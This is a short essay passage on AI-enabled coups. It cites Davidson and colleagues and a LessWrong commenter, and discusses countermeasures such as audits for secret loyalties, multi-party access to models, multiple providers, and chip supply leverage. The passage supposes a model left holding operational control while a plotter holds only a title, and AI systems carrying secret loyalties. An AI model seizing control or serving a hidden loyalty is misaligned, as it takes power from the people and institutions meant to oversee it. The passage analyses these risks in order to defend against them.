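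Even this actor would depend on the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that a plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A plotter who had dismissed the soldiers and engineers might be left with only a title while the model had operational control.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing frontier models among several parties, and buying from several providers. These measures have to be in place before someone takes control, because afterwards they would require the permission of the person they were meant to restrain. A foreign chip supplier would be harder for him to control. His machines would keep failing, and unless he had his own chip factories, the supplier could gradually weaken him by refusing to replace them.
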